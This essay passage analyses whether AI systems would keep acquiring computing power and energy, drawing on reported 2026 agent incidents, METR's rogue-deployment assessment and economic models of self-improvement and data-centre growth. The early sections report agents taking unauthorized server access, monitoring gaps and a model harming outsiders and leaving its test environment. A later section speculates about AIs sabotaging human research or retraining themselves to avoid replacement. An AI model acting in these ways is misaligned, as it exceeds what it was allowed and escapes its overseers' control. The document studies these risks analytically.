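The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* nevertheless calls the incident "a clear instance of unauthorized resource acquisition". This is consistent with Wijk and colleagues' findings, since access to a server is a resource even if an agent wants it only to pass a test. The incidents at both companies therefore support a weak form of premise 1, in which an agent tries to get whatever helps with its current task, including things its operators would never allow. The argument for conflict requires agents that keep expanding, which the investigators did not find.

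METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a group would need computing power that nobody had assigned to it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment.

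An AI system can seek more resources without wanting to grow. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training, which rewards models for attacking problems aggressively with whatever means they can find. A model might then take more computing power to solve a hard problem, or to make it look solved. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary, reports that METR saw no long-term power-seeking goals at any of the four companies, but that monitoring had gaps.

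### Older and newer models

These studies don't measure resource-seeking across successive model generations, so evidence of a trend has to come from related behaviour. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through the simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might behave better in a real system, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. The improvement also hasn't been steady from one model to the next. Mythos 5 was the most prone of all the models tested to act against outsiders or leave its test environment.

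Anthropic found that biased reasoning declined when it added more alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. If the same training made models less willing to take resources, those resources would still be just as useful to them. The total number of incidents also depends on how often models get an opportunity. A model that took the harmful action at 30% of opportunities, but had three times as many of them, would still take it slightly more often than a model that did so at 80%.

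## Whether self-improvement needs more computing power

An AI with all the computers it needs for its current task could still seek more in order to become more capable. Whether it would do so depends on whether it would choose to improve itself and how much hardware that would take.

### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

A more capable AI would usually be better at achieving its goal, so self-improvement looks like an obvious instrumental goal. But an AI that builds a more capable successor has to make sure the successor shares its goals. Human developers face the same alignment problem, and the AI may be no better at solving it than they are.

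The economist Joshua Gans modelled this with a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones own. In Gans (2018), *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, an AI that makes paperclips starts out with no strength. To gain any, it has to switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. The second AI would soon become stronger than the first and take its resources. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the second AI switched off.

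The paperclip-making AI would, however, switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they gain no strength and it can withhold resources from them. Gans therefore predicts an AI that keeps getting better at making paperclips but obtains its materials through voluntary trade. Its demand for materials could still grow, since it might learn through research how to use wood as well as metal.

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other, specialised AIs, and that it can't make them share its goal. Even a specialised AI given the goal of handing over everything it takes might keep accumulating power to be certain of success, like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. But Gans concedes that the danger returns if a single AI can learn to gain power while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open how likely that is.

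In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib thinks these assumptions can be disputed and tries to do without them. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a failure and a dangerous rival for metal. The first AI would run the same risk if it retrained itself, because the resulting AI might no longer care about bending.

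Salib's case depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities:

1. recognising the risk from a more capable AI
2. improving AI
3. aligning the improved AI with their own goals

Salib expects AI systems to understand the danger of self-improvement first, become able to improve themselves next, and solve alignment last, because each ability seems harder than the one before. Most people can understand why a smarter machine with different goals would be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore expects AI systems to wait until they have solved alignment before improving themselves. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems could influence it.

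The order in which an AI gained its capabilities would affect when it improved itself. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the risk of doing so would start at once and stop when it noticed the risk. An AI that solved alignment first would have no reason to wait. Salib argues that this second case, if likely, would be good news for people, because it would mean that alignment is easier than improving AI, which people already know how to do.

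Even if Salib is right about the order, an AI might recognise the risk and accept it. Suppose an AI expects to make a million paperclips by itself, while a successor that shared its goal would make 100 million and any other successor would make none. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 1%. An AI that wants exactly one million, and is already 99% sure of getting them, should refuse unless it is more than 99% sure that the successor would make exactly that many. Salib's argument therefore works best for goals that can be fully met, which give an AI less reason to expand.

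Waiting can also be risky. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects people to replace it within a year might train a successor that has a 30% chance of sharing its goals, if a successor trained by people would have a 5% chance.

Salib also acknowledges that people could keep building more capable AI themselves. To prevent this, AI systems would have to cooperate with each other and perhaps sabotage human research. So far, models are helping with that research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is compatible with Salib's argument, which concerns agents with goals of their own to protect. But a model has little to lose from a successor if it is only trying to finish its current task,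 which is what Anthropic concluded about the models behind its 2026 break-ins.

If Salib is right about the danger of creating a misaligned successor, an AI that wanted to become more capable would have a stronger reason to expand physically. An AI that retrains itself may end up with different goals, whereas one that moves to faster chips keeps the same software. Salib calls this a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, although an AI that ran much faster might still develop new priorities, and people would be more likely to notice if it built a chip factory. Making copies could be riskier, because if an AI wants to be the one bending metal, its copies would compete with it for the metal.

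### What improvement uses

The training run that produces the final model can be a small part of a developer's research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such runs took 10% of OpenAI's in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Developers also increasingly use compute to run AI models that do research.

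All of this can happen on chips that a company already owns, so whether improvement requires expansion depends on what AI is improving.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software, which makes it better at improving software again. This loop needs no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Existing factories can produce them, but companies still have to manufacture and install them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, whose chips run more AI, which designs better robots. This loop needs ever more chips and factories.

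The loops also take different amounts of time. Training a new leading model takes about three months, producing a large stock of better chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last.

They estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating, about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These figures are partly guesswork and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The high figure for chip production comes from the idea that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. They therefore consider the route with the most physical expansion the most likely to keep accelerating.

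Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which a more capable model brings in more revenue, the company spends some of it on chips, and the chips help produce a still more capable model. They say this is already happening, as part of people's demand for AI.

### When progress speeds up by itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines might not cause the explosion that I. J. Good predicted, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find.

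Whether AI progress can accelerate without additional chips or human researchers depends on how much better AI speeds up discovery. Let A be the level of AI technology, measured for example by algorithmic efficiency, and let Ȧ be the pace of discovery, or how much A increases in a year. The growth rate is Ȧ/A, so it stays the same if A and Ȧ both rise by 1%. With chips and researchers fixed, progress accelerates only if a 1% gain in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%, which means the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is greater than 1.

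Better technology can affect the pace of discovery in two ways. As an illustration, suppose a 1% gain in A directly raises Ȧ by 0.4%, because researchers can build on it, even though they have already found the easiest ideas. The gain also makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises Ȧ by another 0.4%. The total elasticity is

0.4 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.2

which is above the threshold. If AI were only half as useful in research, the total would be 0.4 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.8, which is below it.

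If ε is the elasticity, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − ε) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

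Ten doublings, which make the technology about a thousand times better, take just under six years with an elasticity of 1.2 and about 20 years with an elasticity of 0.8. Progress below the threshold continues but slows, and a company that wants to keep up the pace has to add chips or researchers.

The elasticity can also change over time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI keeps halving the compute for that process, the total falls from 100 units to 75 and then to 62.5, but never below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

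### Whether more researchers can make up for a lack of chips

With a fixed stock of chips, better software can supply more and more AI researchers, but they may all have to wait to run experiments on the same hardware. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute.

They gathered 27 observations of pay, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that every company chose the cheapest mix of labour and compute for its research. The elasticity of substitution is then the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, so enough extra researchers can make up for a lack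 of chips, but they are complements if it is below 1, and extra researchers eventually stop helping.

Whitfill and Wu's first model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive, because models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, a company that hired a million researchers without running more of these large experiments would not progress any faster.

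A software intelligence explosion is possible if labour can replace compute and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If labour can't replace compute, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

Their data can't show which model is right. They had no figures for research compute at each company in each year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. In their second model, this keeps the number of large experiments constant, which they admit could make the result badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with the estimate that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The results wouldn't change if the true ratio differed from a third by the same factor every year, but they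 could if it varied over time.

Estimates from other industries suggest that computing power could be a bottleneck. The research group Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies such figures to AI research. With equal weights on labour and compute, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up software progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ / (1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

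| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

An elasticity of 0.7 would limit the pace to five or six times today's. Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. AI researchers can test ideas on small models and stop unpromising tests early, while a company that makes washing machines has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment. More efficient algorithms also let AI researchers run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips.

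Forethought adds that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This counts against the near-zero elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because with an elasticity that low, extra researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, which would have let extra researchers make up for some of the loss.

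Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of compute would start to matter only after progress had become much faster. It gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite such bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as software improving enough within a year, on the same hardware, to match the effect of at least 100,000 times more training compute. Forethought describes this as a rough research note, and the estimate rests largely on judgement.

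### Estimates of whether software is enough

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be in research for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

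They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. With the 6.5 figure, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so one more point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Capability had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

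Comparing 9% with 15% is still a weak basis for ruling out acceleration. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point. The threshold is uncertain too. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which by the same formula would lower the threshold to about 7%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, because companies now run much more AI for coding, and that would raise the threshold. They expect the gain per point to be increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

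In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Tadepalli argues that neither can replace the other. Many copies of a weak model can't do the work of a strong one, just as many first-year students couldn't do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people delay the rest, and if only capability improves, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

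The return on each kind of progress, efficiency and capability, is roughly the number of times it doubles when total research input doubles. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the annual logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, which gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The estimated capability return is 3.45, based on METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

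To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for the inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency return had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, a firmer result that makes it the more likely obstacle.

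The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. Suppose labour and experiments each contribute half of research progress. If the compute for experiments stopped growing, only the labour half would still increase, and the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to roughly 0.5.

Some algorithms may also need larger hardware to be useful. In a study Tadepalli cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale improved efficiency by a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed the remaining factor of only about 2.6.

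Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute and C is capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

With 100 units of training compute, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 200 adds nothing more unless training compute also grows. If progress worked this way, software improvements would soon require more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for larger hardware because companies kept buying it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

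Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a figure close to Tadepalli's by a different method. It starts with image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raises this to 4 to include capability improvements and gains made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 1.7, because experimental compute and hardware scale would no longer grow, and finally to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Its range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate, so the estimate is weak evidence of acceleration.

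But software could improve a great deal without crossing the threshold. Forethought considers a scenario in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. Its middle estimate is that software progress would immediately become eight times faster. Forethought assumes that software now doubles in quality about every three months, so it would then double about every 11 days.

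Without a final limit on software, Forethought's formula implies that the first ten doublings would take about 98 days with a return of 1.2, and about 230 days with a return of 0.6, which is well below the threshold. In both cases, software would become a thousand times better in less than eight months on the same chips.

This depends on the initial speed-up, which Forethought estimates could be anywhere from 2 to 32 times. It also depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. If the elasticity were 0.7, as in manufacturing, the pace could never become eight times faster. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that the new models are safe.

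### How this affects the demand for chips

If software improvements are enough, an AI could become far more capable without expanding beyond the data centres where it already runs. Growing energy use would then have to come from something else, such as an unlimited goal or people's demand for AI.

More chips would still help. With Forethought's middle values, doubling the chips used to run both experiments and AI researchers would make software progress about 50% faster. An AI trying to improve quickly would therefore have some reason to get more chips. New chip factories take years to build, and a rapidly improving AI might become a thousand times more efficient before the first one opened. Existing chips would be more attractive because the AI could use them at once. Most of them would belong to someone else, so an AI could have a reason to take computers from people even if the world's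 total stayed the same.

If software improvements alone are not enough to sustain self-improvement, compute is a bottleneck and extra chips are more valuable. A company with millions of AI researchers waiting to run experiments would gain little from adding another million, but a lot from a second data centre. An AI limited by compute would have a strong instrumental reason to acquire hardware. It would also improve more slowly, because making chips and building factories takes time, so people would have longer to notice and respond.

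An AI might face these situations one after the other. Davidson and colleagues expect anyone who wants rapid AI progress to start with software, which has the shortest delays, then turn to chip technology and later chip production as the easier gains run out. A software intelligence explosion could therefore postpone the demand for hardware rather than remove it. By the time better algorithms became hard to find, the AI would be much better at getting chips, but it would seek them only if becoming more capable still served its goal.

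## How fast AI's use of computing power and energy can grow

An AI that wanted more hardware could expand only as fast as somebody made the chips and powered them. The best guide to that speed is the growth of the past few years, almost all of which came from people's demand for AI.

### Growth up to late 2026

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Electricity use has grown more slowly. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). For scale, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Data centres designed for AI used about 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Global electricity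 use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× | 5 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | 10 months |
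| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres (2025) | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Electricity used by all data centres (2025) | 1.17× | 4.4 years |

Better chips explain much of the spread in these growth rates. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so electricity use grows more slowly than compute. The two records for a single data centre fit this well, since 3.3 divided by 2.3 is about 1.4. Epoch AI also found that the power needed for the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year while their compute grew four- to fivefold. Part of that difference comes from better chips, and the rest comes from longer training runs, which spread the calculations over more time.

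By the same reasoning, the power needed for each quarter's new chips should grow by about 80% a year (2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8), yet AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity in 2025. Chips use no electricity until they're installed, and they don't always run at full power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or 263 TWh over a year at full power. The IEA's projections imply that AI-focused data centres used only roughly 150 TWh in 2025, partly because many of the chips arrived late in the year.

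Total electricity use by data centres grew even more slowly because most data centres aren't designed for AI. On these figures, use by AI-focused centres rose from about 100 to 150 TWh, while use by the others rose by only about 20 TWh, from more than 300.

The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity, with AI-focused ones using 465 TWh. Electricity use would grow by an average of about 14% a year for all data centres, while for AI-focused ones it would grow by about 25%, half their rate in 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, instead extends the recent trend and finds that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The IEA's 465 TWh is an average of only 53 gigawatts for the whole world. The gap is partly because Ostrovsky's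 figure is for capacity, which is always higher than average use. The IEA also bases its projection on the number of servers it expects factories to ship, and assumes that shortages will slow growth.

Growth already shows some signs of slowing. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

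The sites now under construction also suggest slower growth. The largest data centre in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by mid-2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, a Microsoft project in Wisconsin, should have 2,263. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies have little time left to start a larger one. However, the list is incomplete, and each estimate could easily be off by 40%.

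### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Better chips and algorithms could increase the total energy that AI uses. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that better steam engines made power from coal cheaper, so people found more uses for it and burned more coal. Jevons rejected the idea that using fuel economically reduces consumption, writing that "the very contrary is the truth" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024).

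Economists use the term "rebound" for the increase in use that follows an efficiency gain. The rebound usually offsets part of the energy saving. In the Jevons paradox, the extra use outweighs the saving, so total energy use rises.

Which of these happens depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Let η be efficiency, meaning the number of tasks an AI completes with one unit of energy, and suppose the price of a task falls in proportion as η rises. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the number of tasks rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, the number of tasks is proportional to η^e. Dividing by η gives the energy:

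energy use ∝ η^(e − 1)

The table shows what happens when efficiency improves tenfold.

| Elasticity (e) | Number of tasks | Total energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), Jevons and some later economists thought energy use would inevitably rise, while others have denied it. In this formula, it rises only if the elasticity, e, is above 1. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) likewise lists elastic demand as a condition for rebound. It predicts that even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, the gains would go into deeper reasoning and wider use instead of saving energy. That 10,000-fold gain would raise energy use about sixfold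 if e were 1.2 but cut it by 60% if e were 0.9, so a forecast of this kind depends on measuring e quite precisely.

### How strongly demand responds to price

The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more energy in 2025 while each task took a tenth as much, they must have completed about 15 times as many tasks. The elasticity that would produce this is

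log 15 / log 10 ≈ 1.2

which is just enough for the Jevons paradox.

This calculation gives an elasticity near 1 almost regardless of the data. Google reported a 33-fold fall in the energy per text prompt over the year to May 2025. Using 33 instead of 10 gives 1.1, and using 5 gives 1.25. Because energy use changed far less than efficiency did, the formula counts nearly all of the efficiency gain as rebound.

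The calculation also attributes all the growth to lower prices, when some of it would have happened anyway. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users in 2025 as the year before. If the new users came because they had heard about AI or because the models had improved, lower prices explain only the fivefold rise in tasks per user, and the elasticity was only 0.7 (log 5 / log 10). Without new users, greater efficiency would have halved energy use. But lower costs may have attracted some of the new users by allowing companies to offer AI for free.

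Tasks also came to need more computing power and energy. By the IEA's rough estimate, the processors use about 0.05 watt-hours when a medium-sized model writes a short text, and about 50 watt-hours when an agent works through several steps of reasoning. If one such agent task replaced one in every thousand short texts, energy use would double with no change in the number of tasks. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) therefore divides the response to lower prices into greater use and more complex agents. The figure of 15 times as many tasks is unreliable because it treats all tasks as comparable.

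Data centres also use electricity for training and experiments, which depend on what companies hope to sell later. Investors who expect a large market may pay for this work even if today's customers don't buy more when prices fall.

Customers' responses to price changes give a more direct measure of e. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy the use of hundreds of models from competing providers. They compared day-to-day price changes by providers offering the same model and found an elasticity just above 1. But when one provider cuts its price, some of its new business comes from rivals, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for the Jevons paradox in the short run.

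The estimates are preliminary, and a price change lasting a few days can't show what developers would invent after years of cheap AI. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that this longer-run effect is large. According to the paper, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual price, demand rose sharply as uses such as bulk document processing became affordable. But other models were also improving at the time, so it's unclear how much of the growth came from the lower price.

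Demirer and colleagues also found that the price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Customers had used much of the gain to move to better models. But for many uses, such as translation, they chose models well below the best, which suggests that some of their demand for quality can be met.

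Demand for text could also level off, because people have only so much time to read. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches, would use about 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of one watt-hour each, which is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use. Kauf (2026) adds in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

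Kauf concludes that the projected growth depends on new uses such as agents. An agent can run all night without anyone reading what it writes, so human attention limits its energy use much less, though the client's budget still limits it. Demand for AI might then level off only when further work by agents is no longer worth its price, and nobody can yet estimate that point.

### Who pays for the growth and what slows it

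Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. AI developers rent much of it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Building data centres has become too expensive for technology companies to finance entirely from their own income. The IEA estimates that the necessary investment will total $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030. A leading AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was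 unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA is more cautious, noting that share prices along most of the AI supply chain stopped rising in late 2025 as investors began to worry that spending was running ahead of income.

The current growth would in any case end fairly soon for lack of money. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of the American economy in early 2026. If that share rose by 75% a year, the rate at which the largest companies planned to increase their capital spending in 2026, it would reach 100% in less than eight years.

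Electricity costs little compared with the data centre it powers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years costs about $3,500, less than a tenth of the price of the data centre capacity that uses it. Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, and cites xAI, which opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days using gas turbines.

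But buyers can't always get equipment quickly, whatever they pay. The IEA gives these waiting times:

- **Transformers:** two to three years.
- **Gas turbines:** around five years.
- **Grid connections:** five to ten years in many places.

By January 2026, large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had requested more than 230 gigawatts of grid connections, while the state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, but their requests delay the others. According to Kauf, developers in the United States have proposed 47 gigawatts of gas plants at their own sites to avoid waiting for the grid. They still have to wait for turbines, and the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants worldwide by 2030.

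AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. The leading AI systems of 2027 should use about seven times as much of it as those of 2023. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks. Analysts cited by the IEA think memory factories can supply at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

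People can also block this growth. Opposition and other obstacles stopped or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

These shortages slow growth, but a tenfold increase in the price of memory suggests that demand is still rising. The IEA expects the shortages to ease after 2030 and thinks electricity use could then exceed its central projection. An AI seeking hardware for its own ends would have to wait for turbines and memory too, unless it took over existing computers.

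### What exponential growth can and cannot show

At an average rate, 485 TWh a year is about 55 gigawatts. All the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, three million times as much. If data centres' electricity use grew by 17% every year, it would match the sunlight after

ln(3,000,000) / ln(1.17) ≈ 95 years

It would match all the electricity the world uses today much earlier, after about 27 years.

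The result depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If data centres used a tenth as much electricity today, their use would take only 15 more years to match the sunlight. From today's actual level, it would take about 111 years at the 14% annual growth that the IEA projects up to 2030, and about 505 years at 3%.

The calculation shows that growth can't continue at today's rate for even a century on Earth. It can't show when growth will slow, because shortages of money or turbines, or a lack of further uses, could stop it much earlier. It also extends a trend in people's demand for AI, rather than in AI systems' own demand for computing power and energy.

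Premise 2 doesn't require demand to grow at a constant percentage rate. An AI's demand for electricity could rise by the same number of gigawatts each year. The AI could also keep seeking more electricity after the supply had stopped growing, because a physical limit on supply would not by itself limit how much an AI with an unlimited goal has reason to seek.

### Waste heat

Heat would become a problem before electricity use matched the power Earth receives from sunlight. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. If data centres added 1% to this heat, Earth would have to warm slightly to radiate the extra.

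The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so its temperature must rise by about 0.25% for it to radiate 1% more heat. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (−18°C), so it would have to warm by about 0.6°C to radiate that extra 1%. This estimate leaves out knock-on effects, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. At 17% annual growth, data centres would take about 64 years to reach the point where they produce heat equal to 1% of what Earth radiates.

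How much an AI's energy use warms the planet depends on the energy source. Nuclear and fossil fuels release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although panels on bright desert sand absorb more than the sand would. An AI could therefore use much more solar than nuclear power before it overheated the planet, but the panels would need land.

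Heat is already an engineering problem in data centres. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA. The best large sites now use 10–20% more electricity than their computing equipment needs, while older ones use 50–70% more. Replacing the older sites would save a good deal, but at a site with a 20% overhead, even perfect cooling and power distribution could reduce consumption by only a sixth.

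### How much more efficient computing could become

Ordinary computers constantly erase information, for instance when they overwrite an old number with a new one. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, must release at least

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

of heat at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Cooling the chip lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves.

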